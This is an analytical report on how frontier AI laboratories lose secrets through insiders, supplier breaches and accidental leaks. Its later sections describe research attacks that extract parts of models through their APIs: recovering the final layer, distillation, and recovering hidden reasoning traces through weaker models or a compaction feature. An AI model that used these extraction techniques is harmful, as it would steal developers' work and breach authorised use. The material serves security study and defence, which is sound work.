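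Alfozan is charged with using or trying to use a device to intercept spoken communications, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). The charge carries up to five years in prison. In a later court filing, AsiaOne reported in November, prosecutors allege that he was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI venture, and that he searched OpenAI's internal documents for executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. His lawyers did not respond to a request for comment. Bhutia (2026), in *Espionage Comes For AI*, rightly cautions that his Saudi connections don't prove that he acted for a government.

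OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken "model weights, source code, or customer data". That list does not include conversations, which are what a microphone would record. Forlini adds that by mid-October, with the investigation still open, neither the company nor the FBI had found evidence of any leak. The FBI said that executives used the room to discuss unpublished research and technical progress, so even a few days of recordings could have contained algorithmic secrets.

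| | Ding, Google | Li, xAI | Alfozan, OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Taken or sought** | Chip, machine and cluster-software designs | Confidential AI technology, allegedly | Executives' conversations, allegedly |
| **Form** | Over 1,000 files | Files | Sound |
| **Controls in place** | Logging, data-loss prevention, badges, contracts | Security software on laptops, contracts | Sweeps, cameras, access restrictions |
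| **What exposed it** | New uploads from China, then news of an investor pitch | A review of logs | A sweep of the room |
| **Time to exposure** | About 19 months | 17 days | A few days |
| **Recovered** | Work devices, personal devices, contents of both accounts | xAI sought return and deletion; extent not established | Two recorders; no leak found by mid-October |
| **Status** | Seven theft convictions stand; appeal under way | Temporary order against Li, September 2025; suit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend, February 2026 | Charged in October 2026; no verdict |

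### Testing RAND's levels on the device

RAND puts insiders in OC3, the third of its five classes of attacker, so a laboratory at ISL3 should be able to stop most insiders. Yet RAND adds monitoring for hidden radios and a ban on bringing outside devices into secure areas only at ISL4. ISL3 forbids using personal devices and USB drives for work, but that rule protects computers and would not obviously cover a gadget that somebody plugs into a television.

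A laboratory that had taken every measure at ISL3 could therefore have missed this device, even though the person accused belongs to the class of attacker that ISL3 should stop. The equipment doesn't seem to have required a state's resources. The recorder in the FBI's photograph carries the name of Seeed Studio, which sells inexpensive electronics to hobbyists. OpenAI may still be right to call it sophisticated, since somebody could have added elaborate software to cheap parts.

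RAND's scheme could be defended on two grounds. First, other ISL3 measures might have caught the plan earlier. Software that flags unusual behaviour could have detected an engineer asking about executives' rooms and calendars, though not the questions he allegedly asked through his spouse's account. Second, an insider who works for a government may belong in a higher class. But nobody has established that Alfozan worked for one, and a laboratory has to choose its security measures before it knows who is behind an attack.

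One case is too little evidence for redesigning the whole scale, but moving a few measures would cost little. Periodic sweeps of the rooms where people discuss the most valuable work could start at ISL3, while the expensive shielded rooms stay at ISL4. Even with weekly sweeps, a recorder planted at a random time would stay in place for three and a half days on average, and longer if the searchers miss it.

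Forlini treats the suspect's return to the room on 5 October as a continued breakdown in security, which may be too harsh. OpenAI says it restricted his access to systems and parts of the office and arranged the timing of his dismissal with the FBI. The restrictions may have come after the visit, or investigators may have wanted to see who would come back for the device. But if he had already lost access to that room, an ordinary door control failed.

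### What a departing researcher remembers

Ding's files and Li's alleged copying left traces on company systems, and a search team could find the recorder. A researcher who remembers a recipe from her ordinary work leaves no such evidence, and software cannot predict how much of it she will remember in her next job or whether she will use it.

Exit procedures deal mainly with copies. *Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector* (Counihan, Damm and Solowiejczyk) advises companies to recover devices, check security logs and require departing staff to certify under oath what they have returned. It also recommends closer monitoring of valuable employees who are interviewing elsewhere or selling stock. Li's alleged stock sales would have fitted that pattern, but many honest employees at a fast-growing laboratory also sell stock, so the signal would be useful only for deciding whose logs to read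 first. The timing of the review matters more, because xAI could have found the alleged copying before Li left if somebody had read its logs when he resigned.

Sworn statements are a weaker safeguard. Ding signed one and then downloaded the files, which suggests that a laboratory should check an employee's history before accepting such a promise. A statement still has some value because it removes the excuse of having forgotten and can help prove dishonesty later.

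A confidentiality agreement is the main tool for protecting knowledge that staff carry in their memory. It continues after employment ends, and it can make clear that a secret is protected even if nobody wrote it down. Since departing staff may not recognise what is proprietary, an exit interview could name the subjects the laboratory still considers secret. It should not repeat the details, which the researcher may have half forgotten.

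Federal law also limits such agreements by protecting anyone who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of the law. That protection doesn't cover disclosures to a private organisation, such as the outside safety group in OpenAI's dismissals. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company and threatened the equity they had already earned if they refused. Overreaching terms like these can make staff distrust the legitimate parts of an exit procedure.

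### Non-compete clauses and paid notice

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters in California, where an employer generally cannot avoid the problem by forbidding a researcher to join a competitor for a year. State law voids such clauses with narrow exceptions, mainly for people who sell a business. Since 2024, it has also treated them as unenforceable wherever the employee signed them. A researcher can therefore leave one laboratory and start at another immediately.

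California's ban on non-compete agreements still lets employers forbid current staff from competing with them. Google's contract did this, and Ding's start-up is the kind of activity it was meant to prevent. California's ban also benefits the laboratories that complain about losing people, since they hire from each other. The legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that this free movement helped Silicon Valley overtake its rivals on the east coast.

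Other places allow employers to delay a move to a competitor if they pay for the delay. In Britain, an employee who resigns may spend the notice period on "garden leave", at home on full pay and without access to company systems. Courts there may also enforce a non-compete clause that is no broader than the business needs. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that some Google DeepMind staff in Britain had paid non-competes of up to a year. Massachusetts generally caps non-compete clauses at a year and requires employers to pay at least half the person's salary or provide another agreed benefit.

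A paid delay makes what the person remembers less valuable, because the field advances and the person forgets details. That could work well for a tuning trick that will be out of date in six months, but poorly for an idea that stays useful for years. It also relies on the person not talking to friends at other laboratories during the delay.

### When remembered know-how becomes a protected secret

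It is unlawful to take a trade secret by memorising it. In 1999 the Supreme Court of Washington State ruled that insurance salesmen could be liable for using client details they had memorised, just as if they had taken a written list. But courts also let employees use their general skill and experience, which are hard to separate from trade secrets in AI research.

A laboratory that sues a former employee must identify the secret precisely enough to distinguish it from what other specialists know. The information must be valuable because others don't know it and can't easily work it out by proper means, and the laboratory must have taken reasonable measures to protect it. The laboratory also needs evidence that the former employee took, disclosed or used the secret improperly, or threatens to.

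In the earlier example of the training recipe, the exact point at which the learning rate rises could meet these conditions, but the researcher's sense of when a training run is going wrong probably could not, even if she developed it at the laboratory's expense. The failed variation that wasted six weeks might also qualify. According to the notes to the model law that most American states have adopted, knowledge of what doesn't work can be a trade secret. But a former employee uses that knowledge by not running an experiment, so its use is very hard to prove.

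California courts also reject the theory of inevitable disclosure, which lets judges in some other states bar a person from a job they could hardly do without using their old employer's secrets. Federal trade-secret law similarly allows a judge to restrict someone's new job on evidence of threatened misuse, but not merely because of what the person knows. The temporary order against Li fits this rule, since xAI had presented evidence about copied files. If he had left with only his memory, xAI would have had a much weaker case for the order.

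### Why "reasonable measures" is a low bar

A central dispute at Ding's trial was whether Google had taken reasonable measures to protect its secrets. His lawyers argued that more than 160,000 people could open many of the 105 documents, that some documents had no confidentiality notice and that Google's labels were inconsistent. "No one seemed to know what the system was," one of them told the jury. They also pointed to information that Google had already published in patents. The jury convicted him after deliberating for three hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

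The verdict doesn't establish how many people had access. Jurors may have believed prosecutors, who alleged a much smaller group than the defence did, or they may have accepted the defence's figure and decided that contracts, training, logins and guarded buildings were enough. If they accepted the defence's figure, Google met the legal test even though nearly every employee could read the documents. On RAND's scale, such broad access is a feature of ISL1.

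The test is undemanding because its purpose is to let courts refuse help to owners who never treated their information as secret. In 1970 a federal appeals court heard a case about photographers who had flown over DuPont's unfinished chemical plant to reveal its process to a competitor. A single flight had defeated DuPont's precautions, but they were reasonable, and the court ruled that the company did not have to build a costly roof over the construction site to keep its legal protection.

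A successful theft case usually requires that the owner's security measures were reasonable, even though the thief got past them. A court's approval is therefore poor evidence that the same measures would resist a state, which may have years to prepare and can keep its officers out of an American court's reach. Once a foreign laboratory has learned a training method, a lawsuit can't undo that.

Preparing for the legal test can still improve security. Clear labels help a company prove its case, and data-loss prevention software needs them to recognise sensitive documents. Limiting access to a list of authorised readers provides useful evidence in court and reduces the number of people a spy could approach. But it would be a mistake to stop there because the lawyers are satisfied.

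### Thefts that never reach a court

Court records are the strongest evidence for the order and timing of events. Ding's case shows when each event happened and how long Google took to react, and his lawyers had a chance to challenge the evidence. Complaints and charging documents are weaker because each presents facts chosen by one side, and many civil cases settle before anyone tests those facts. Companies also ask courts to seal technical details, so the public may never learn how valuable the stolen material was.

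A larger problem is that only some thefts reach a court. The victim must notice the theft, identify a suspect within reach of the law and accept the publicity. A company may prefer to dismiss the suspect quietly. People who copy files are more likely to appear in the records than people who remember or overhear secrets, even if the second group is larger.

We can therefore infer almost nothing about the total number of thefts from three known cases. The total would be about six if companies detect and publicise half of all such thefts, or about sixty if they detect and publicise one in twenty, and nobody knows which proportion is closer. Bhutia reports that Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, said on a podcast in October that he was "90 percent" certain China has spies inside Anthropic and OpenAI. He may be right. Ding's acquittal on the espionage charges isn't evidence against his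 claim, because it concerned one engineer's intentions, and court files wouldn't include a spy nobody has caught.

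## Break-ins, supplier leaks and accidental exposures

Ding, Li and Alfozan all had legitimate access to the companies where they worked. A company with loyal staff can still lose secrets if an outsider breaks in, a supplier loses its clients' files, or somebody publishes the wrong file. The confirmed incidents of this kind since 2023 involve OpenAI, Anthropic, the French developer Mistral and several suppliers. None of these incidents is publicly known to have required a state's resources.

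### The messages at OpenAI

Early in 2023, a hacker broke into an online forum where OpenAI employees discussed the company's latest technologies, and stole details about the design of those technologies from their discussions. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models, according to two people cited in a New York Times report republished by The Star. Of the incidents in this section, this is the clearest case of algorithmic secrets being stolen.

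The public account leaves out how the hacker got in, how long the access lasted and how many messages the forum held. OpenAI's executives told staff at a meeting in April 2023 but did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They did not report the break-in to the FBI either, because they took the hacker for a private person and knew of no link to a foreign state. That was a weak reason, since a private individual can sell stolen information. The New York Times published the story in July 2024.

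A chat archive is useful to a thief because it often explains why a team built something the way it did and what it tried first, which the code alone may not show. The archive also keeps growing, and an intruder using the account of somebody who joined a channel today can usually read years of earlier messages. AsiaOne reported that some OpenAI employees worried for the same reason about the research documentation the company kept on Slack and GitHub.

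Limiting each technical channel to the people who need it would have reduced what one account could reveal. Deleting old messages would also help, but researchers search them to avoid repeating failed experiments.

### Instructions that contractors have to read

Laboratories pay outside firms to recruit people who write example answers, compare a model's responses and mark its mistakes. These contractors need instructions, which reveal what a laboratory thinks is wrong with its model and what it wants instead. This is know-how about post-training, but seldom the most valuable kind, because a guide to judging answers doesn't explain how the laboratory uses the judgements to train the model.

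In June 2025 Business Insider found that Scale AI, one of the largest of these firms, was running projects for Google, Meta and xAI in public Google Docs. Its reporters reviewed 85 documents, totalling thousands of pages, that anyone with the link could open. Some were labelled "confidential", and strangers could have edited some, according to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*. At least seven were Google's confidential instruction manuals. Business Insider described guidance on fixing the trouble Google's chatbot Bard had with complex questions, and a list of about 700 prompts for making xAI's model better at conversation.

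Nobody has established how long the links were open. Google renamed Bard in February 2024, so some of the manuals were probably well over a year old when reporters read them, though Scale may not have made them public from the start.

The arrangement was convenient because a firm with thousands of temporary workers can send them all one link and never has to add or remove anybody. But anyone with the link could open the files, including contractors who had left and people they had forwarded it to, and Scale would have struggled to work out who had read what. Scale told Business Insider that it was investigating and had switched off public sharing in the systems it managed, a step it could have taken at any time.

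Mercor, which does similar work for Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, lost its data through a compromised software library. In late March 2026, a criminal group called TeamPCP used stolen credentials to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a free library that connects applications to AI services. These versions stole passwords and access keys from any computer they were installed on. They were removed after about 40 minutes, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), or possibly several hours, according to Nolan's *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (2026). Mercor confirmed that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected.

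Lapsus$, an extortion gang, then claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data. It is unclear how the gang got it. According to court filings and the hackers, the data includes 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and about three terabytes of interview recordings and identity documents. Lapsus$ also published samples that appeared to include Slack messages and internal support tickets.

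No one has confirmed whether the hackers took any laboratory's algorithmic secrets. The Next Web reports that they may have obtained labelling rules, criteria for selecting data and training strategies. The breakdown by size can't show whether they did, because even a thousand documents as long as the 60-kilobyte recipe in the earlier example would take up only 60 megabytes, less than 0.002% of the total. The Slack messages and tickets are more worrying than the recordings, because that is where contractors ask about instructions they don't understand.

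Meta stopped all its work with Mercor indefinitely after the breach, according to two sources cited in *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After Data Breach* (2026), a WIRED report. OpenAI investigated but kept its projects going. Meta's decision doesn't prove that its methods were among the leaked files, because a cautious client would pause work before it knew what had leaked. The security firm Halborn also links the leak to a later incident in which unauthorised people used Mythos, a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release. If the link is real, a supplier's files can help an outsider reach a laboratory's systems even when the files contain no training method.

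By July, Mercor was in talks that would double its valuation to $20 billion, according to *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026). Losing Meta must have hurt, but investors evidently didn't treat the breach as fatal. Laboratories that want better security from suppliers will probably have to demand it in their contracts.

A firm that serves several competitors is risky even if nobody hacks it, because its staff learn what each client wants. By December 2026, the founders of Micro1 and Scale AI were criticising Mercor for selling training data to Chinese clients. Both firms compete with Mercor, so the critics have a commercial interest in the accusation. Mercor's chief executive denied helping anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, according to Куликова, in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*. Scale has also had a conflict of interest since June 2025,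 when Meta bought 49 percent of it while it was still working for Meta's competitors.

### Copies on other people's machines

TeamPCP attacked again in May 2026, this time through TanStack, a set of free tools for building web pages. The attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 software packages, according to Sharma, a consultancy founder writing for the privacy association IAPP. Two of the computers that installed them belonged to OpenAI employees.

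OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the malicious code got into some of the internal code repositories that two employees could open. OpenAI confirmed that the code took "only limited credential material" and no other information or code. The company hired an outside forensics firm, replaced the exposed credentials and found no sign that anyone had used them.

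OpenAI was partly lucky that the attackers built their software to collect passwords and keys, because software with the same access could have copied design documents or training code. How much it could have taken depended on what the two employees were allowed to read. If they had been able to open every project in the company, which staff complained to Reuters was once normal, their two infected laptops could have exposed nearly all of its research code.

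Mistral's losses are harder to judge. The company reported in a security notice (Mistral, 2026) that the attack involved one developer's device and did not affect its wider infrastructure. Malicious versions of its software packages were online for about three hours. According to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*, Mistral also confirmed to reporters that the criminals had compromised a code management system, but said that its core repositories and research environments were safe.

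TeamPCP, by contrast, offered about 450 repositories for sale and claimed that they held code for training, fine-tuning and running models, including future projects. The file names in its advertisement look plausible, and one refers to internal fine-tuning code. But Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack* points out that the group supplied no samples. The asking price was $25,000, or about $56 per repository. That would be very low for a frontier developer's best training methods, though criminals may not know what such methods are worth. Mistral probably lost some internal code, but there is no good evidence that it lost an algorithmic secret.

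Later that month, according to the security company Sophos, the group infected a GitHub employee's computer through a code editor extension and copied about 3,800 of GitHub's internal repositories. GitHub told The Hacker News (2026) that it had no evidence that customers' repositories were affected. A laboratory that keeps research on GitHub, as OpenAI has, can decide which of its employees may open a file, but it depends on GitHub to keep intruders out of the servers.

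This kind of dependence can run through several companies. Fireworks, which provides AI systems and tools to more than 10,000 customers, suffered two breaches in October 2026. In one, criminals attacked an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines, then used it a day later to reach those machines. They gained access to datasets and "other AI-related data" (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). Notion, which makes software for shared documents, then announced that the breaches had affected some of its customers, who may never have heard of Fireworks or its cloud provider. Fireworks has not said publicly whether the data included anyone's training methods.

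### Anthropic publishes its own code

Anthropic had two accidents within days of each other in March 2026, neither involving a hacker. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in the first, the company left close to 3,000 unpublished files open to the public, including a draft announcement of Mythos. According to BeyondMachines, Anthropic blamed human error in setting up its content management system, the software companies use to prepare web pages. The files were extra copies in a publishing tool, outside the laboratory's research systems. A draft announcement can help competitors plan by revealing that a model exists and what it can do, but it doesn't explain how to build the model.

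In the other accident, Anthropic published version 2.1.88 of Claude Code with its source map, a file that translates the published code back into the original. Claude Code is the program through which Anthropic's models write and edit software on a customer's computer, and Anthropic distributes it through npm, a public library of software packages. Before publishing such a program, a company normally compresses the code and replaces meaningful names with short, arbitrary ones. It keeps the source map for its own debugging.

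Chaofan Shou, an intern at another company, announced the discovery at 4:23 a.m. New York time on 31 March, according to VentureBeat (2026). The map allowed anyone to reconstruct about 512,000 lines of code in 1,900 files. Anthropic removed the package promptly, but *Inside Claude Code* reports that developers had already made more than 40,000 copies. In a statement that TechSpot reproduces, the company called the incident "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach" and said it exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials. Competitors could read the code whether or not the incident counted as a breach, although the distinction matters when deciding whom to blame.

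The code was mostly product code, with some know-how that could count as algorithmic secrets. It showed how Claude Code organises its agents, connects them to tools and carries out their actions, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). A good way of managing a coding agent could be what RAND calls a deployment secret. The leak also revealed potential features Anthropic had not announced. It did not include model weights, and none of these accounts mentions a training method.

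VentureBeat called the leak a "strategic hemorrhage of intellectual property", which seems too strong. Every customer already had a scrambled copy of the program, and a patient engineer could have worked out much of it. The leak made that work unnecessary, but Anthropic could never have kept the program entirely secret while it ran on customers' computers.

More troubling, an earlier version of Claude Code had already exposed its source map in February 2025. Anthropic fixed the problem, but it came back thirteen months later, as NDTV's *Anthropic's AI Coding Tool Leaks Its Own Source Code* also notes. A later change to the release process can easily undo a fix that depends on somebody remembering a setting.

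### What would have stopped them

| Incident | Time exposed | Algorithmic secrets? | Ordinary control | Advanced measure that would not have helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's messages, 2023 | Not disclosed | Yes, in design discussions | Access by role; deletion of old messages | Soundproof rooms |
| Scale AI's documents, 2025 | Unknown; possibly over a year | Some, on post-training | A ban on public links; supplier audits | Security clearances for the clients' own staff |
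| Mercor, 2026 | Bad package online for 40 minutes to several hours; length of the intrusion unknown | Possible, unconfirmed | A delay before installing new packages; fewer client files | An isolated training network at the client |
| Anthropic's draft files, 2026 | Not disclosed | None reported | Files private by default | Monitoring for insiders |
| Claude Code, 2026 | Hours, but the copies remain | Some, on deployment | An automatic check of each release | Encrypted storage of the source code |
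| OpenAI's two laptops, 2026 | Not disclosed | None taken, according to OpenAI | A delay before installing new packages; access by role | Shielding against stray radio signals |

A waiting period for new software seems to give particularly good protection for the effort involved. Somebody noticed the malicious LiteLLM and Mistral packages within hours, so a computer that refused any version less than three days old would not have installed them. OpenAI was already introducing such a setting after an earlier attack, but it had not yet reached the two laptops. OpenAI says the new configuration would have prevented the download. Waiting also delays urgent security fixes, so somebody has to be able to approve those early. The protection also depends on other people examining the new version in the meantime.

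A few lines of code could have blocked the publication of any Claude Code package that contained a source map. A size limit might also have caught it, since the map alone took up almost 60 megabytes. Such a check works every time, even when a tired engineer might miss the file.

Supplier audits would have had mixed results. An auditor who opened a few of Scale's documents from a private computer would have found the public links in minutes. At Mercor, an auditor visiting in January could not have found a malicious package that TeamPCP published in March, but could have asked which client files Mercor was keeping and why. A laboratory can also give its suppliers less information by dividing instructions among separate groups of contractors, hiding its own name, and stating a rule without the research behind it. Contractors will sometimes do worse work when they don't know a task's purpose,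 so the laboratory has to accept some loss of quality.

The advanced measures in the table are useful, but they protect other places. Anthropic had been using egress limits and two-person approval for its model weights for ten months when it published Claude Code's source. Neither control applied to a program the company was deliberately releasing to the public. Similarly, a laboratory could build an underground training centre and still lose the instructions it had sent to a contractor.

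The advanced measures are still worthwhile. A foreign intelligence service can use an open link as easily as a reporter can, but it can also try something harder if the link is closed. RAND's experts judged that even amateurs could exploit exposed credentials and badly configured systems, so it makes sense to fix those first. A laboratory that has fixed them is safer from criminals and accidents but may still be an easy target for a state.

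### Why the known cases can't give a rate of theft

Nearly all of these incidents became public because somebody wanted publicity. Lapsus$ posted samples to pressure Mercor, TeamPCP advertised for buyers, Shou announced his discovery online, and reporters looked for Scale's documents. A competent spy would avoid attention and leave the files where they were, so the public record overrepresents accidents and extortion attempts relative to espionage.

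Disclosure law makes the imbalance worse. US states require companies to notify people whose sensitive personal information has leaked, and the hackers who breached Mercor may have taken the Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 people. A company that loses only a training method generally has no such duty. OpenAI's executives reasoned similarly about a break-in in 2023, and other laboratories may have done the same with break-ins that no reporter has heard of.

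Investigators can search only the records that a company kept, so "no evidence" of theft means more at a company with detailed logs than at one with few. Sharma observes that OpenAI's assurance after the TanStack attack "matters" but "also has a boundary". OpenAI's account is stronger than most because the company named what left the repositories and involved an outside firm. Mistral's notice doesn't mention the repositories that TeamPCP claimed to have, so it can't resolve the dispute.

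A more direct way to measure leaks is to plant false secrets and wait for somebody to use them. *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) reports that the security company Dragos sent AI services about two million prompts containing unique web addresses and fake credentials between July and November 2026, and that outsiders later used some of them. A laboratory could plant similar bait in its chat archive or in the files it gives to contractors. The method works for addresses and passwords because using one sends a signal to its owner. But a thief can try a stolen training recipe on his own computers without the laboratory receiving any signal.

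## Tests of what leaks through AI models and coding tools

Outsiders can study a laboratory's work without breaking in, because laboratories let millions of people use their models. Researchers have tested how much somebody can learn from a model's answers. They have also begun to test AI coding tools, which matter because they may read much of what a laboratory's staff write.

### What the 2024 experiments recovered

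Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the last layer of two OpenAI models through the interface that any paying customer could use. When a language model reads a text, it reduces it to a list of h numbers, where h is the model's width. The last layer is a table of numbers, W, that turns this list into a score for every word or word fragment the model could write next:

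scores = W × internal list

A vocabulary might have 100,000 entries, while h was between 768 and 8,192 in the open models the researchers used for practice. The scores for different texts can therefore vary in only h independent ways. This means the rank of a table of collected scores can't exceed h, and it reaches h once the table covers enough different texts. In one open model with a width of 2,048, new scores stopped adding information after about 2,048 texts. The same calculation also yields W, but mixed with an unknown h-by-h table that the method can't remove.

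The researchers found the widths of two small, older OpenAI models, ada (1,024) and babbage (2,048), for $1 and $2, and extracted their last layers for $4 and $12. They also found the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo for $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed these widths and asked the researchers not to publish them. The researchers estimated that extracting the last layers of those two versions would cost $2,000 and $8,000, but didn't do it.

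The extracted layer is a small part of a model. In LLaMA 65B, an open model, the last layer has 8,192 × 32,000 numbers, about 0.4 percent of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the layer before it. They had OpenAI's permission for the experiments, and OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the method or make it more expensive. The leak came from features that let software developers adjust and inspect the scores of individual words. These features had legitimate uses, so closing the leak made the interfaces less useful to customers.

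### Copying a model without learning its recipe

People use "stealing a model" for several different things. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, describe how somebody can copy a model's behaviour by distillation. The copier sends questions x to the target model M, records the answers M(x), and trains a new model M′ to make this sum as small as possible:

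sum over all questions of L(M′(x), M(x))

L measures how far the new model's answer is from the original model's. Distillation can transfer useful abilities, but it doesn't reveal to the copier how the original developer produced them.

Inferring a model's design, such as its width, is a separate task. Carlini and colleagues mention earlier work in which an attacker on the same server as a model could find the sizes of all its hidden layers. Zhao and colleagues judged in 2025 that recovering all the parameters of a model with billions of them was still impractical.

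Neither approach reveals much about the training recipe in the earlier example. Someone could ask the finished model many questions without discovering that the hardest documents came late in training, or that the learning rate briefly rose at that point. Zhao and colleagues mention research on patterns that fine-tuning leaves in a model's behaviour, which may give hints about the process, but far less than another laboratory would need to reproduce the recipe.

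A training recipe can be valuable without anyone else's outputs. Microsoft AI taught its model MAI-Thinking-1 to reason through reinforcement learning, starting "with no prior exposure to reasoning traces" (Microsoft AI, 2026). The company partly credits a robust recipe for keeping the training going over thousands of steps. A laboratory that can do this doesn't need to copy a competitor's reasoning, while one that only copies may need fresh outputs each time its competitor improves.

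Distillation still reduces what a laboratory gains from secrecy. A competitor who gets part of the improvement from the model's answers has less reason to steal the recipe.

### Hidden reasoning

Many models now write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. This text, called a reasoning trace, is good training material because it includes intermediate steps and corrections. It may also contain clues about how the developer trained the model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google therefore hide the full trace from customers and show at most a summary.

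To avoid storing every trace, the companies sent each one to the customer in encrypted form, and the customer's software returned it with the next question. Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, found that they could get around this protection by having a weaker model from the same company write out a stronger model's trace. They tried this on 120 programming problems with models from all three companies. For most problems, the length of the recovered text closely matched the amount of reasoning the company had reported. That suggests the copies were faithful, although the researchers had no originals to compare them with. They estimated that recovering 10,000 traces would cost about $720. The method stopped working after they warned the companies.

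OpenAI's first repair was incomplete. *Stealing OpenAI Reasoning Traces via Compaction Smuggling* (Becker, 2026) reports that in August the security firm Xint found another way to extract reasoning traces, through a feature that compresses long conversations. It worked at every level of reasoning effort that Xint tried. OpenAI fixed it on 23 October and paid a $6,000 reward. *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers* (Mascellino, 2026) points out that Xint warned of large-scale distillation but did not report training a model on what it recovered.

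OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an operation that began in early July, in which the operators tried to collect models' reasoning for their own use. They manipulated exchanges with the models without breaking the encryption or getting into a database. According to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, OpenAI linked part of the campaign to people associated with the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI but offered no hard evidence.

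Even perfect encryption might not be enough. In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) trained a helper model to invent detailed reasoning that fitted a question and its answer. They then trained two small public models, Qwen and Llama, on that reasoning. Collecting 10,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini cost $173. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on MATH500, a set of competition problems.

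| Further training material | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2 | 42.1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 68.4 | 13.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers and reasoning summaries | 19.8 | 16.4 |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers, with invented reasoning | 76.0 | 52.4 |
| Traces and answers from DeepSeek-R1, a public model | 72.2 | 59.6 |

Training on answers and summaries alone made both student models worse, so hiding the full reasoning stops the simplest kind of copying. Adding invented reasoning helped, but the helper model that wrote it had learned to do so from DeepSeek-R1's traces, which are free to anyone. Llama did better when the researchers trained it directly on those traces, without using GPT-5.4 mini. Both students stayed far below GPT-5.4 mini's score of 91.4, and Qwen made no progress on a separate coding test.

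These results don't show that hidden reasoning is useless. GPT-5.4 mini performed only about as well as DeepSeek-R1 on these tests, so the copier had little to gain. Zhang and colleagues expect their method to help most when the target is much stronger than any model the copier already has. Frontier laboratories have such models, so a test on one of their best current models would be more informative.

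On 20 November OpenAI published *Combatting adversarial distillation*, which describes a defense that combines changes in model training with safeguards, detection and enforcement. OpenAI found that student models learned more from exact traces than from summaries, at least for coding and defensive security. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's internal test, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 percent against GPT-6.2 Astra. This is a large improvement, but at 0.2 percent a million attempts would still yield 2,000 successes if nobody stopped them. An internal test also covers only attacks its designers thought of, and Xint had succeeded by finding one that an earlier repair didn't cover.

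O'Shei objects that customers pay for this reasoning and need to see it to notice when an agent goes wrong. This is a fair objection, since a summary may leave out the first sign of trouble. The laboratory can still read the full trace, so the loss mainly affects the customer.

### The September advisory and the dispute over Chinese progress

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to CyberInsider, the companies had sent millions of requests, involving billions of tokens (words or word fragments), to models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI since at least late 2024. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew. According to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of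 China-based AI distillation campaigns*, they also accepted that distillation is in itself a legitimate research technique.

MeriTalk reports that the agencies advised laboratories to look for suspicious patterns of use, share what they find, and subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers. AFCEA adds that one warning sign is a new account that immediately uses as much as its subscription allows. Altered answers could make the copied data less useful, but a wrongly suspected customer would also get worse answers and might never know why.

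Limiting each account's requests does little against a well-organised campaign. An earlier White House memo, quoted by Lawfare, describes copiers using tens of thousands of proxy accounts. Google had reported one attack of 100,000 queries. If those queries were spread over 20,000 accounts, each account would send five, which no ordinary limit would catch. A laboratory would have to recognise that the accounts belong together, which might require information from cloud companies or other laboratories.

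Officials and experts disagree about how much of China's AI progress comes from distillation. The agencies took the scale of the campaigns as a sign that distillation was a critical part of China's AI industrial policy, according to CyberScoop. Just Security quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, making the more modest and defensible claim that theft through distillation is "part of the reason" for the rapid progress of Chinese models. Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, argued that the abilities of distilled models may not last, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

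The laboratories have evidence that somebody collected their models' outputs. ASIS International reports that executives from OpenAI and Anthropic told a US House committee that they had detected such activity from China. It is much harder to show what those outputs contributed to a finished model.

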